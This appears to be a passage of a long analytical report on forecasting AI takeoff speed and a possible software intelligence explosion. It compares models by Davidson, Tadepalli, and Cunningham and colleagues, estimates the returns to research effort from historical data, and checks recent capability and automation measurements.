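For the second step, Davidson had to guess how much effective compute each level of automation requires. His median estimate for AGI was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times less, and he interpolated between the two. He was very unsure about this gap, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he allowed it to be anything from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion.

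One argument for a small gap comes from chimpanzees, whose brains have about a third as many connections as ours. If even a well-trained chimpanzee couldn't do a fifth of human work, tripling the size of an AI model, which takes only about ten times the training compute, might be enough to cross the gap. The tasks within a job also depend on one another, so AI that can take over a fifth of them may be nearly good enough to take over the rest. But AI's unusual strengths, such as speed and memory, may let it do a fifth of the work long before it can do all of it. Machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, without being close to doing them all.

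The length of the takeoff depends on the gap and on how fast effective compute grows. A 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross if effective compute grows tenfold a year, almost six years if it grows fivefold, and two years if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth would probably be above fivefold and could reach a hundredfold. In his model, investment follows its old trend until a "wake-up" date, when investors realise how important AI is, and then grows about as fast as munitions spending in wartime. He put that date around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten considered far too late.

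AI's help with research provides the rest of the acceleration. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, Davidson expected it to do 20–40% of the tasks in AI research and to make that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. This speedup then keeps growing. In his simulations, AI's help shortens the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The table gives his probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100.

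| Case | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median requirement of 10^36 operations | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Median requirement of 10^31 operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 10^36 operations, counting only tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The first two rows differ only in how hard AGI is to train. If it is easier, companies reach it while they can still expand quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips, and before hardware nears its physical limits. Davidson's three-year median assumes that AGI is hard to train, so it doesn't suit a forecaster who expects AGI within a few years. Takeoffs in the third row are longer because they are measured from when AI reaches 20% of research tasks, which happens before it reaches 20% of all tasks.

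Davidson also allowed for bottlenecks among research tasks. Economists describe these with a number ρ, which is 1 when extra output on one task can fully make up for missing output on another, and is lower the more the tasks depend on each other. Davidson set ρ to −0.5. At that value, if AI did half the tasks at unlimited speed while people's output on the other half stayed the same, research would go only four times as fast.

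Epoch AI's website *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change these assumptions and rerun the model. Astral Codex Ten reported that small changes easily moved the date of AGI but rarely removed the acceleration. The acceleration did disappear under a preset for conservative assumptions, and also when extra researchers working at the same time were assumed to add almost nothing. Every run includes the same feedback loop, so the robustness of the acceleration is weaker evidence than it may seem. Astral Codex Ten also suggested that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date matches prevailing opinion, but considered this less of a problem for takeoff speed, on which no prevailing opinion existed.

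### Adding up the feedback loops

Davidson's model has 16 main inputs and about 50 minor ones, so it is hard to see which produce the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a simpler condition that also applies while people still do much of the research. They used elasticities, which measure the percentage effect of a 1% change in each input.

Algorithmic efficiency A affects the speed of its own improvement, dA/dt, in two ways. Earlier discoveries directly make later ones easier or harder. Better algorithms also raise AI capabilities C, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the loops add:

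total = (effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on dA/dt)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up research by 0.3%. The total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8. Because this is below 1, progress slows, and each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 13%. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.3 rises to 0.5, the total becomes 1.2. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by about 15%, even with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

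The total minus 1 is the exponent e in the feedback equation. Under full automation, the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through AI researchers has strength λ, so e is again λ − β. But the condition applies with or without full automation, so progress can accelerate while people still do some of the work, and it can slow down after AI has taken over all of it. Researchers can check the condition without knowing exactly how people and AI work together, as long as they can measure how much faster research goes when AI improves.

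The elasticities can change, so a total above 1 today doesn't guarantee acceleration next year. If better AI has to wait for people to make decisions or for chips to run experiments, the next gain in capabilities will speed up research less than the last one did.

Better AI can relieve some of these shortages by raising a company's revenue, or the output of the whole economy, which helps pay for more chips and data. The exact condition for acceleration is more complicated when several stocks grow at once, and Cunningham and colleagues take it from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026). In that version, the loop through AI capabilities in the first example contributes 0.6 / (1 − 0.2), or 0.75. If spending on training compute and data adds 0.2 and spending on research compute adds 0.1, the total is 1.05, so progress accelerates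 even though no single loop could sustain the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower than the loop through software. Politics can also interrupt them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The software loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, where a program can check each answer. AI could therefore become superhuman at optimising algorithms while remaining unreliable at less well-defined work. Growth in algorithmic efficiency would accelerate, but each doubling might add less to broad capabilities than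 the one before.

In that case, takeoff speed would depend heavily on the end points. AI might go from good to superhuman at mathematics and programming within months but take many years to do the same across all office work. The gap could also close suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns new skills from very few examples, which would help with everything else.

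Even within AI research, some parts are easier to automate than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The table starts with a training run that uses 50 units of compute for each process.

| Improvement in the second process | Compute for the whole run | Overall efficiency, relative to the start | Overall gain from improving the second process by another 1% |
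|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 2× | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10× | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100× | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Even if the second process were perfect, the 50 units of the first would remain, so overall efficiency can at most double. Progress might accelerate at first, when the second process accounts for half the cost. As that share shrinks, the loop weakens and the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The spurt lasts longer only if AI also learns to improve the first process.

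Spurts can also end because an algorithm nears its natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) compare such research to picking apples, where AI quickly gathers the ones within its reach and then has little left to pick.

A trend fitted during a spurt will overestimate later growth. Forecasters can guard against this by checking where the gains come from. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take large training runs to evaluate. Large gains from new model designs would therefore be better evidence that the acceleration can last.

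### Capability and efficiency

The idea-production equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into tasks that depend on one another. He also separates AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He keeps the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

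The next table applies his formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers, using the same degree of dependence between tasks as Davidson. It measures total research effort in human researchers. The right-hand column shows the effect of a hundredfold gain in efficiency on the same chips.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips can do the work of 9,000 researchers | Chips can do the work of 900,000 researchers |
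|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 277,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 874,000 |

In the top row, only efficiency improves. A hundredfold gain less than doubles research effort, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. Even unlimited efficiency would raise it only to 8,000. Economists call it the Baumol effect when some necessary tasks improve much faster than others and the slow ones increasingly determine the overall pace.

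The left-hand column shows the opposite failure, where further gains in capability add nothing once AI can do 90% of the tasks. The company has 1,000 people and AI labour equivalent to 9,000, so total effort can't exceed 10,000. Letting AI do more tasks only spreads the same chips across more work.

A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress, and both must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that when A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Tadepalli's two conditions are

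efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here σ, which is two thirds in the table, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. The efficiency condition ensures that the automated workforce grows fast enough, and the capability condition ensures that the human bottleneck shrinks fast enough. In the long run, the slower kind of progress determines the overall pace.

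For example, if λ = 0.6, β = 0.5, and efficiency rises in proportion to A (η = 1), the efficiency condition holds because 0.6 is above 0.5. The capability condition then requires μ to be above 0.28, which means each doubling of A must remove at least 17.5% of the tasks that still need people.

In this model, the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and an explosion is still possible. A forecaster can therefore measure how fast automation is progressing, which is easier than determining whether it will ever be complete.

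The model assumes that μ stays constant, though. If the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones, μ will fall and people will become the bottleneck. Tadepalli also counts better work on a task as efficiency, so enough mediocre attempts at one task can still replace a brilliant one. He considers that more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole. Finally, his "compute" includes only what runs the automated researchers, not what they need for experiments and for training new models, so an explosion might still not happen even when both conditions hold.

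### Compute for experiments and training

Astral Codex Ten reproduces a calculation of how fast software could improve without such bottlenecks. If 20,000 researchers need two years to double the quality of AI software today, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, a doubling might take 100 times as many, or 4 million. A company that had just trained AGI could run perhaps 100 million automated researchers on a tenth of its training compute, and they would do that much work in weeks.

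But those researchers would also want to test their ideas. Experiments already take up most of the compute used for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. If each idea needs a large experiment, most of the 100 million researchers would be waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, using changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli describes a range from no substitution to easy substitution.

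Estimates of how easily compute can replace researchers depend on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Suppose a company doubles its research staff while its experimental compute grows sixteenfold. If useful experiments stay the same size, each researcher can run eight times as many, and the company has apparently used cheap compute in place of people. If experiments also have to be 16 times as large, the company can run only as many as before, which leaves half as many for each researcher. The same spending figures would then be evidence that researchers and experiments are hard to substitute for each other.

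Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the staff alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, compute is the bottleneck.

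Compute for training could also hold progress back. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many new algorithms, in other words, pay off mainly in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

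C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability C from 5,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute. A software intelligence explosion, in which compute is fixed by definition, would stop there.

Another possible explanation for Gundlach's finding is that researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale, because companies were expanding their training runs every year. If compute were fixed, researchers would look for other kinds of algorithms and might find them. We can't tell from past data how many of these exist, because companies have had little reason to look for them.

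### Data and the hardest tasks

A shortage of good training data could limit capabilities even if chips were plentiful. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of this progress, such as filtering low-quality text out of the training set, gives a one-time gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, since AI could help build the exercises that new models learn from. They also cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck.

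More training exercises won't help where nobody can score the answers reliably. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training AI on problems with checkable solutions, and he doubts that even unlimited compute would make current methods succeed in fields without a clear way to rate the results. If he is right, data would limit broad capabilities more than the narrow ones that drive the software loop.

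Research itself includes tasks of this kind, such as deciding which question is worth pursuing. Tadepalli writes that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also model automation task by task, to study how much the speed of automation matters. Outsiders have little data on that speed. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Outsiders can't tell from these whether the remaining tasks are much harder to automate or just haven't been automated yet.

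The evidence on research judgment is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the research decisions of Claude Mythos Preview beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But when METR asked AI models to design evaluations, it found none of them useful. Making one good decision within a project may be easier than designing a worthwhile project. If so, the human share of research could shrink quickly and then stop shrinking when the most important tasks remain.

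### Training time

More chips can shorten a training run, but probably not to nothing. Li and colleagues add a delay to the idea-production equation, so that today's automated workforce depends on the software of some time ago:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

D is the time it takes to turn an improvement into better automated researchers. Any such delay keeps A finite at all times, no matter how high the returns to research effort are.

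Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and returns of 1.386, the total number of times software has doubled eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would be a millionfold better about six months later and a trillionfold better about six months after that. Software would probably reach its limits before then, but the delay alone would not hold growth near today's pace.

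The result assumes that every improvement is subject to the delay, but Ord notes that different improvements take very different amounts of time. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, while better training methods take months and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of useful changes soon if the model itself stays the same, so they would be another source of short growth spurts. He therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long each generation takes, especially for the main stages of training.

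Such reports would help forecasters judge the most extreme takeoffs. If each new model takes three months, only four generations fit into a year, so ten years of progress in one year would require an average of two and a half years' worth from each generation. If each model takes six months, the required average rises to five years' worth.

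## Calibrating the model with historical data

The feedback model needs a value for r, the returns to research effort, whichever loops and bottlenecks a forecaster includes. No company has yet handed all of its research to AI, so nobody can observe r under full automation. Modellers instead estimate it from years when people did the research.

The usual estimate comes straight from the idea-production equation, in which the growth rate of A is E^λ / A^β. Write g_A for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_E for the growth rate of research effort. Rising effort pushes g_A up at a rate of λ × g_E, and harder ideas pull it down at a rate of β × g_A. If g_A stays constant, the two effects cancel:

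λ × g_E = β × g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

If efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, r is 1.5. The forecaster can calculate r from only these two trends, without knowing λ or β separately.

This shortcut assumes balanced growth, in which each quantity grows at a constant rate, so the model depends on how steady the past trends were. If g_A is itself rising or falling at a yearly rate x, the equation becomes λ × g_E = β × g_A + x, and the simple ratio g_A / g_E differs from r by x / (β × g_E). Suppose efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year, research staff double 1.24 times a year and β is 0.5. The ratio is then 1.07, but the true r is about 1.3 if g_A was rising by 10% a year and about 0.8 if it was falling by 10% a year. Efficiency data are far too noisy to show a change of that size, yet such a change determines whether the model predicts acceleration or a slowdown.

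In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho call this division of growth rates the "naive method" and recommend it only for rough calculations. It works well if research effort keeps rising and λ is large. If λ is small, much of the progress would have happened without any hiring, and the ratio wrongly attributes it to the new staff. With at least four measurements of A, researchers can fit λ and β separately, but the estimates depend heavily on how they model luck.

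### The published estimates

Chan and colleagues' worked example averages figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Forethought collected doubling times for efficiency in several fields and compared them with growth in the number of researchers. The doubling times ranged from 16 months for training image-recognition models to 25 days for training AI to play the video game Dota. For language models, efficiency doubled about every eight months for training and every four months for running a finished model, and Forethought used six months for both.

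| Estimate | Central r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Four measures of AI efficiency, staff at leading AI companies |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision, number of authors |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models, number of authors |
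| Forethought | none given | 1–4 | Doubling times in several fields, number of researchers |

Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, though they are not strictly comparable because some are statistical intervals and others express the modellers' judgment. The interval for language models lies just above 1, which favours acceleration because language models are the systems most likely to automate research. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for a third field ran from 0.38 to 2.7.

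Counting authors could bias these estimates in either direction. If the count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and grew faster, research effort rose faster than the count, and the estimate of r is too high. If the count includes many people whose work had no effect on the results, the error depends on whether their numbers grew faster or more slowly than everyone else's.

### Why the growth rates disagree

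Most of the disagreement about r comes from its numerator, the growth of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. A standard figure for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is about threefold. Estimates that include later training and other improvements are higher, such as 3.5-fold or the tenfold figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Estimates that cover only pretraining leave out much of what companies now work on, so they may understate r.

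Training efficiency may also be the wrong quantity, since the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to *run* a model. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research still use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the efficiency of running models.

Outsiders can use prices to track the cost of running models, but prices also reflect other factors. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Part of this fall comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Companies can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute in training, without better algorithms. For models that anyone can download, Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms account for only about a threefold fall a year.

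The numerator is even harder to estimate because some efficiency gains depend on scale. Tadepalli cites an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, based on retraining experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Innovations that help mainly in large training runs account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or 9% a year, that doesn't depend on scale. This is one reason Chan and colleagues think estimates from a period of fast compute growth could overstate r for a period without it.

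The denominator, growth in research effort, varies nearly as much. Research and engineering staff have grown about 23% a year across the whole AI sector and about 2.4-fold a year at leading companies. Companies also use compute for experiments. When Ho and Whitfill counted this compute as research effort, with two thirds of the weight (roughly its share of research spending), total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The table shows three estimates of efficiency growth divided by each of these three rates.

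| Growth in efficiency | r from sector research staff | r from leading companies' staff | r from staff and experimental compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold a year | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold a year | 11.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Some combinations make little sense, such as dividing the progress of the most advanced models by the growth of the whole sector. Those models come from a few companies, which have grown faster than the sector. The middle column best matches progress at the leading companies, but it doesn't account for the compute added along with each new employee.

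The right-hand column needs a different test for acceleration. In a software intelligence explosion, better software adds AI labour but no chips. If labour has one third of the weight in research effort, doubling the automated workforce raises total effort only by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. The effective return is therefore a third of the figure in the table, and r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. On this reading, Ho and Whitfill's evidence points to an effective return below 1. However, this conclusion depends on the weights staying fixed. Chan and colleagues suggest ways around a compute shortage, such as better predictions from small experiments and research that needs fewer experiments.

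The historical record therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. Any single estimate of r depends on how the forecaster defines efficiency and effort, and on whether they assume compute has to grow alongside labour.

### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli's model has separate conditions for efficiency and capability, so he estimates two returns, and both must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion.

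He combines four estimates of efficiency growth. He gives half the weight to the fall in running costs caused by better algorithms, estimated from the prices of downloadable models. He splits the other half evenly among pretraining efficiency, computer vision, and the small gain that doesn't depend on scale. The weighted average is 1.33 doublings a year. The number of staff at leading companies doubles about 1.24 times a year, so the efficiency return is 1.33 / 1.24, or 1.07.

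That result depends on the weights. Using only the running-cost estimate gives 1.36, and using only the gain that doesn't depend on scale gives about 0.1. The ratio also compares growth rates that may never have held at the same time, because the running-cost data cover April 2024 to November 2025, the staff data start in late 2022, and the other efficiency estimates go back to 2012.

#### From time horizons to automated tasks

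To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which nobody has measured directly. He infers this rate from METR's time horizons in four steps.

1. He takes the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, which is 2.8 doublings a year.
2. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. With compute fixed, the horizon would double about 1.3 times a year.
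3. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share of work still left to people is then the share of working hours spent on longer tasks.
4. He estimates how quickly that share falls as the horizon rises.

For the fourth step, he uses a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimates k at 1.31 from the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the work that people still do. If people did 40% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 16% and a second with about 6%. At 1.3 doublings a year, the human share shrinks by about 69% a year.

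Tadepalli compares this with the growth of research effort, allowing for how badly the remaining human tasks hold up the rest. His formula is

capability return = (rate at which the human share shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

With continuous growth rates and 0.61 for σ, the ease of substitution between tasks, this is 1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45.

The result looks comfortably above 1, but several of the steps are weak. METR has measured human times for only 96 of the relevant tasks. Only 15 of those take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. The best models' horizons have since passed that length, so the calculation relies on task lengths for which there is no data. METR also designed its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of the tasks researchers spend their time on. Real models also don't switch from success to failure at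 one length, as GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length showed.

Tadepalli tests the weakest numbers over wide ranges. If he fits k to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52, which would lower the capability return to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, has almost the same effect. Both changes together lower the return to about 0.5. Capability progress is therefore fast enough unless the calibration is wrong in more than one place.

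#### What 49% means

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%.

The 49% figure is the share of draws that produce a software intelligence explosion, from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He states that it is not the probability of an explosion. The model omits shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely. But it also omits one route to an explosion, because it treats AI with better research judgment than any person as merely more efficient at tasks people could already do.

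The simulation is more useful for showing which input matters most. Learning the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency was the smaller of the two returns in 80% of draws. These figures also depend on the chosen ranges, but they are consistent with the published estimates, which differ most about efficiency growth.

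### The value of one more ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough *today* to sustain an acceleration, while people still do part of the research. Their condition is

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency, company staff and compute have each grown roughly threefold a year. They base the last factor on the relation between training compute and the ECI, in which a 1% increase in compute goes with a gain of about 0.065 points and a doubling with about 4.5. They assume that the same proportional increase in efficiency has the same effect, which gives a factor of 6.5.

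The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more efficiency, so the loop can sustain itself only if a model that is one point better adds at least 15% to research effort, enough to produce the next point.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at Claude models released between February 2025 and mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not shown a clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic engineers later reported in a survey that they were four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. At 15% per point, the engineers would have been about nine times as productive.

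The survey probably exaggerates the effect, so the true figure could be well below 9%. But an average over 16 points wouldn't show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last six points, each of those six would have added 26%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the return to research, r. If r is 0.83, as in computer chess, the threshold rises to about 19%. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, it falls to about 8%, and the observed 9% would exceed it. The comparison is rough because the definitions of research effort differ, but it shows that the value of r can change the conclusion.

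Spending offers another check because, if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates how much research effort would rise with a little more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more ECI point is equivalent to 15–30% more AI labour. Even at 30%, AI labour would need to make up about half of research spending for each point to add 15% to total research effort. They think AI labour's share is still low, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

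These results don't contradict Tadepalli's. His returns show where the process leads if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate, while the 9% measures how much AI helped over a period when people still did much of the work. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Every estimate of r so far comes from research that people did or directed. To apply one to automated research, a modeller has to assume that AI labour adds to progress in the same way human labour did. In Lucas's terms, λ and β must stay the same when the researchers change from humans to AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicit by combining people, AI systems and experimental compute into a single quantity of research effort.

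An experiment for METR by Tom Cunningham, Manish Shetty and colleagues (2026) provides some direct evidence against this. They had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with human contributors, they estimated that the contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

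An r estimated from people would have greatly overstated what more spending on those agents could achieve. But this result comes from one small problem, and the curve for the agents comes from a single run. Better models may find improvements that these agents missed, in which case the returns would depend on how fast models improve as well as on how many copies a company runs.

Experiments could test whether the parameters carry over. Besides trials with random compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data and checking how gains change with scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to make randomized trials cheaper. A company could estimate λ for AI directly by giving 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same research problem and the same compute for experiments. Estimating β would take longer, because the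 company would have to measure how much harder progress became after each round of improvements.

### Data that only AI companies have

Much of the uncertainty comes from numbers that AI companies know, or could work out, but don't publish.

| Missing data | What it would help estimate | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train models since 2024, including later training stages | Growth of training efficiency | Uncertain outside estimates |
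| Compute needed to run models at a fixed level of performance | Growth of the automated workforce on the same chips | Prices, which also reflect hardware and profit margins |
| Efficiency gains at several scales of training | How much progress would continue with fixed compute | Retraining experiments with older designs |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | Growth of research effort and the weight of each input | Headcounts and partial estimates of compute, with no breakdown for AI labour |
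| Length and degree of automation of each type of research task | How fast the human share of research is shrinking | METR's tasks and Anthropic's overall totals |

Tadepalli's results suggest that running efficiency should come first. The split of research spending is probably next, because it affects the growth of research effort and shows how much weight AI labour has in the loop. Headcounts would be more useful if companies separated researchers from other employees, since hiring salespeople does not increase research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would measure its contribution more directly than surveys do.

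Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form, because voluntary reports are incomplete and uneven. One year's figures would not be enough to estimate r, which is a ratio of two growth rates. Forecasters need the same measurements for several years, ideally starting before AI does most of the research, to tell whether the earlier relation between effort and progress still holds as AI's share of the work grows.

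## Checking both forecasts against current measurements

A steady trend and the early stage of feedback-driven acceleration produce nearly the same capability scores, so forecasters need other evidence to tell them apart.

If AI is speeding up AI research, progress should keep accelerating without faster growth in compute or staff. The acceleration should also follow the automation of research and be largest where the best AI is used. A one-time change, such as a new training method, can also raise the pace of progress, but it should then level off or fall back.

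### The bend in the ECI

Epoch AI found, with data to December 2025, that the best ECI score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The earlier rate was therefore about 8. A statistician can look for such a breakpoint by fitting a line with one bend:

C = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

C is the best score at time t, and τ is the date of the bend. The slope is b until τ and b + d afterwards. The statistician fits a, b and d by least squares for each of several candidate dates τ, then keeps the date with the smallest error. On Epoch's figures, b is about 7.9 and d about 7.1.

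The search returns a best date even if the true path is a smooth curve or a noisy straight line, because the extra parameters can only improve the fit. In a separate report in April 2026, Epoch AI guarded against this by fitting several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and comparing how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

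Feedback is an unlikely cause of the 2024 bend. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code the company's engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb only in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of just suggesting it. The fitted bend is in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, but they could still be the cause. The fitted line can bend but not jump, so if scores jumped in late 2024, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump.

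The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a related explanation for the faster growth in horizons. Companies have rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scored attempts. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, on top of the growth in its total compute. After that, the share can at most double.

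Growth in the public ECI has not slowed yet. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year, and Epoch's fit to the period since September 2024 gives 14 points a year. This looks like a one-time change to a faster trend. Some feedback is still possible, since AI's help might be keeping growth steady while ideas get harder to find.

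Combining data from several companies can also create an apparent acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total grew faster, which did not require either company's growth rate to rise. The trend in the best ECI score can likewise steepen when a company whose scores are rising faster overtakes the leader.

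### Automation beside output

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic made these ratings itself, using its own models. Li and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August.

Output has risen much less. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times the earlier pace.

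Automation can rise this much while speeding up progress only slightly. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, projects would take 74% as long, and progress would be 1.35 times as fast. Adding agent hours also speeds up progress less than proportionally. Even if an agent's workday were worth a researcher's, OpenAI would have only 4.1 times as much research labour as without agents. With Davidson and Houlden's median λ of 0.3, that would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

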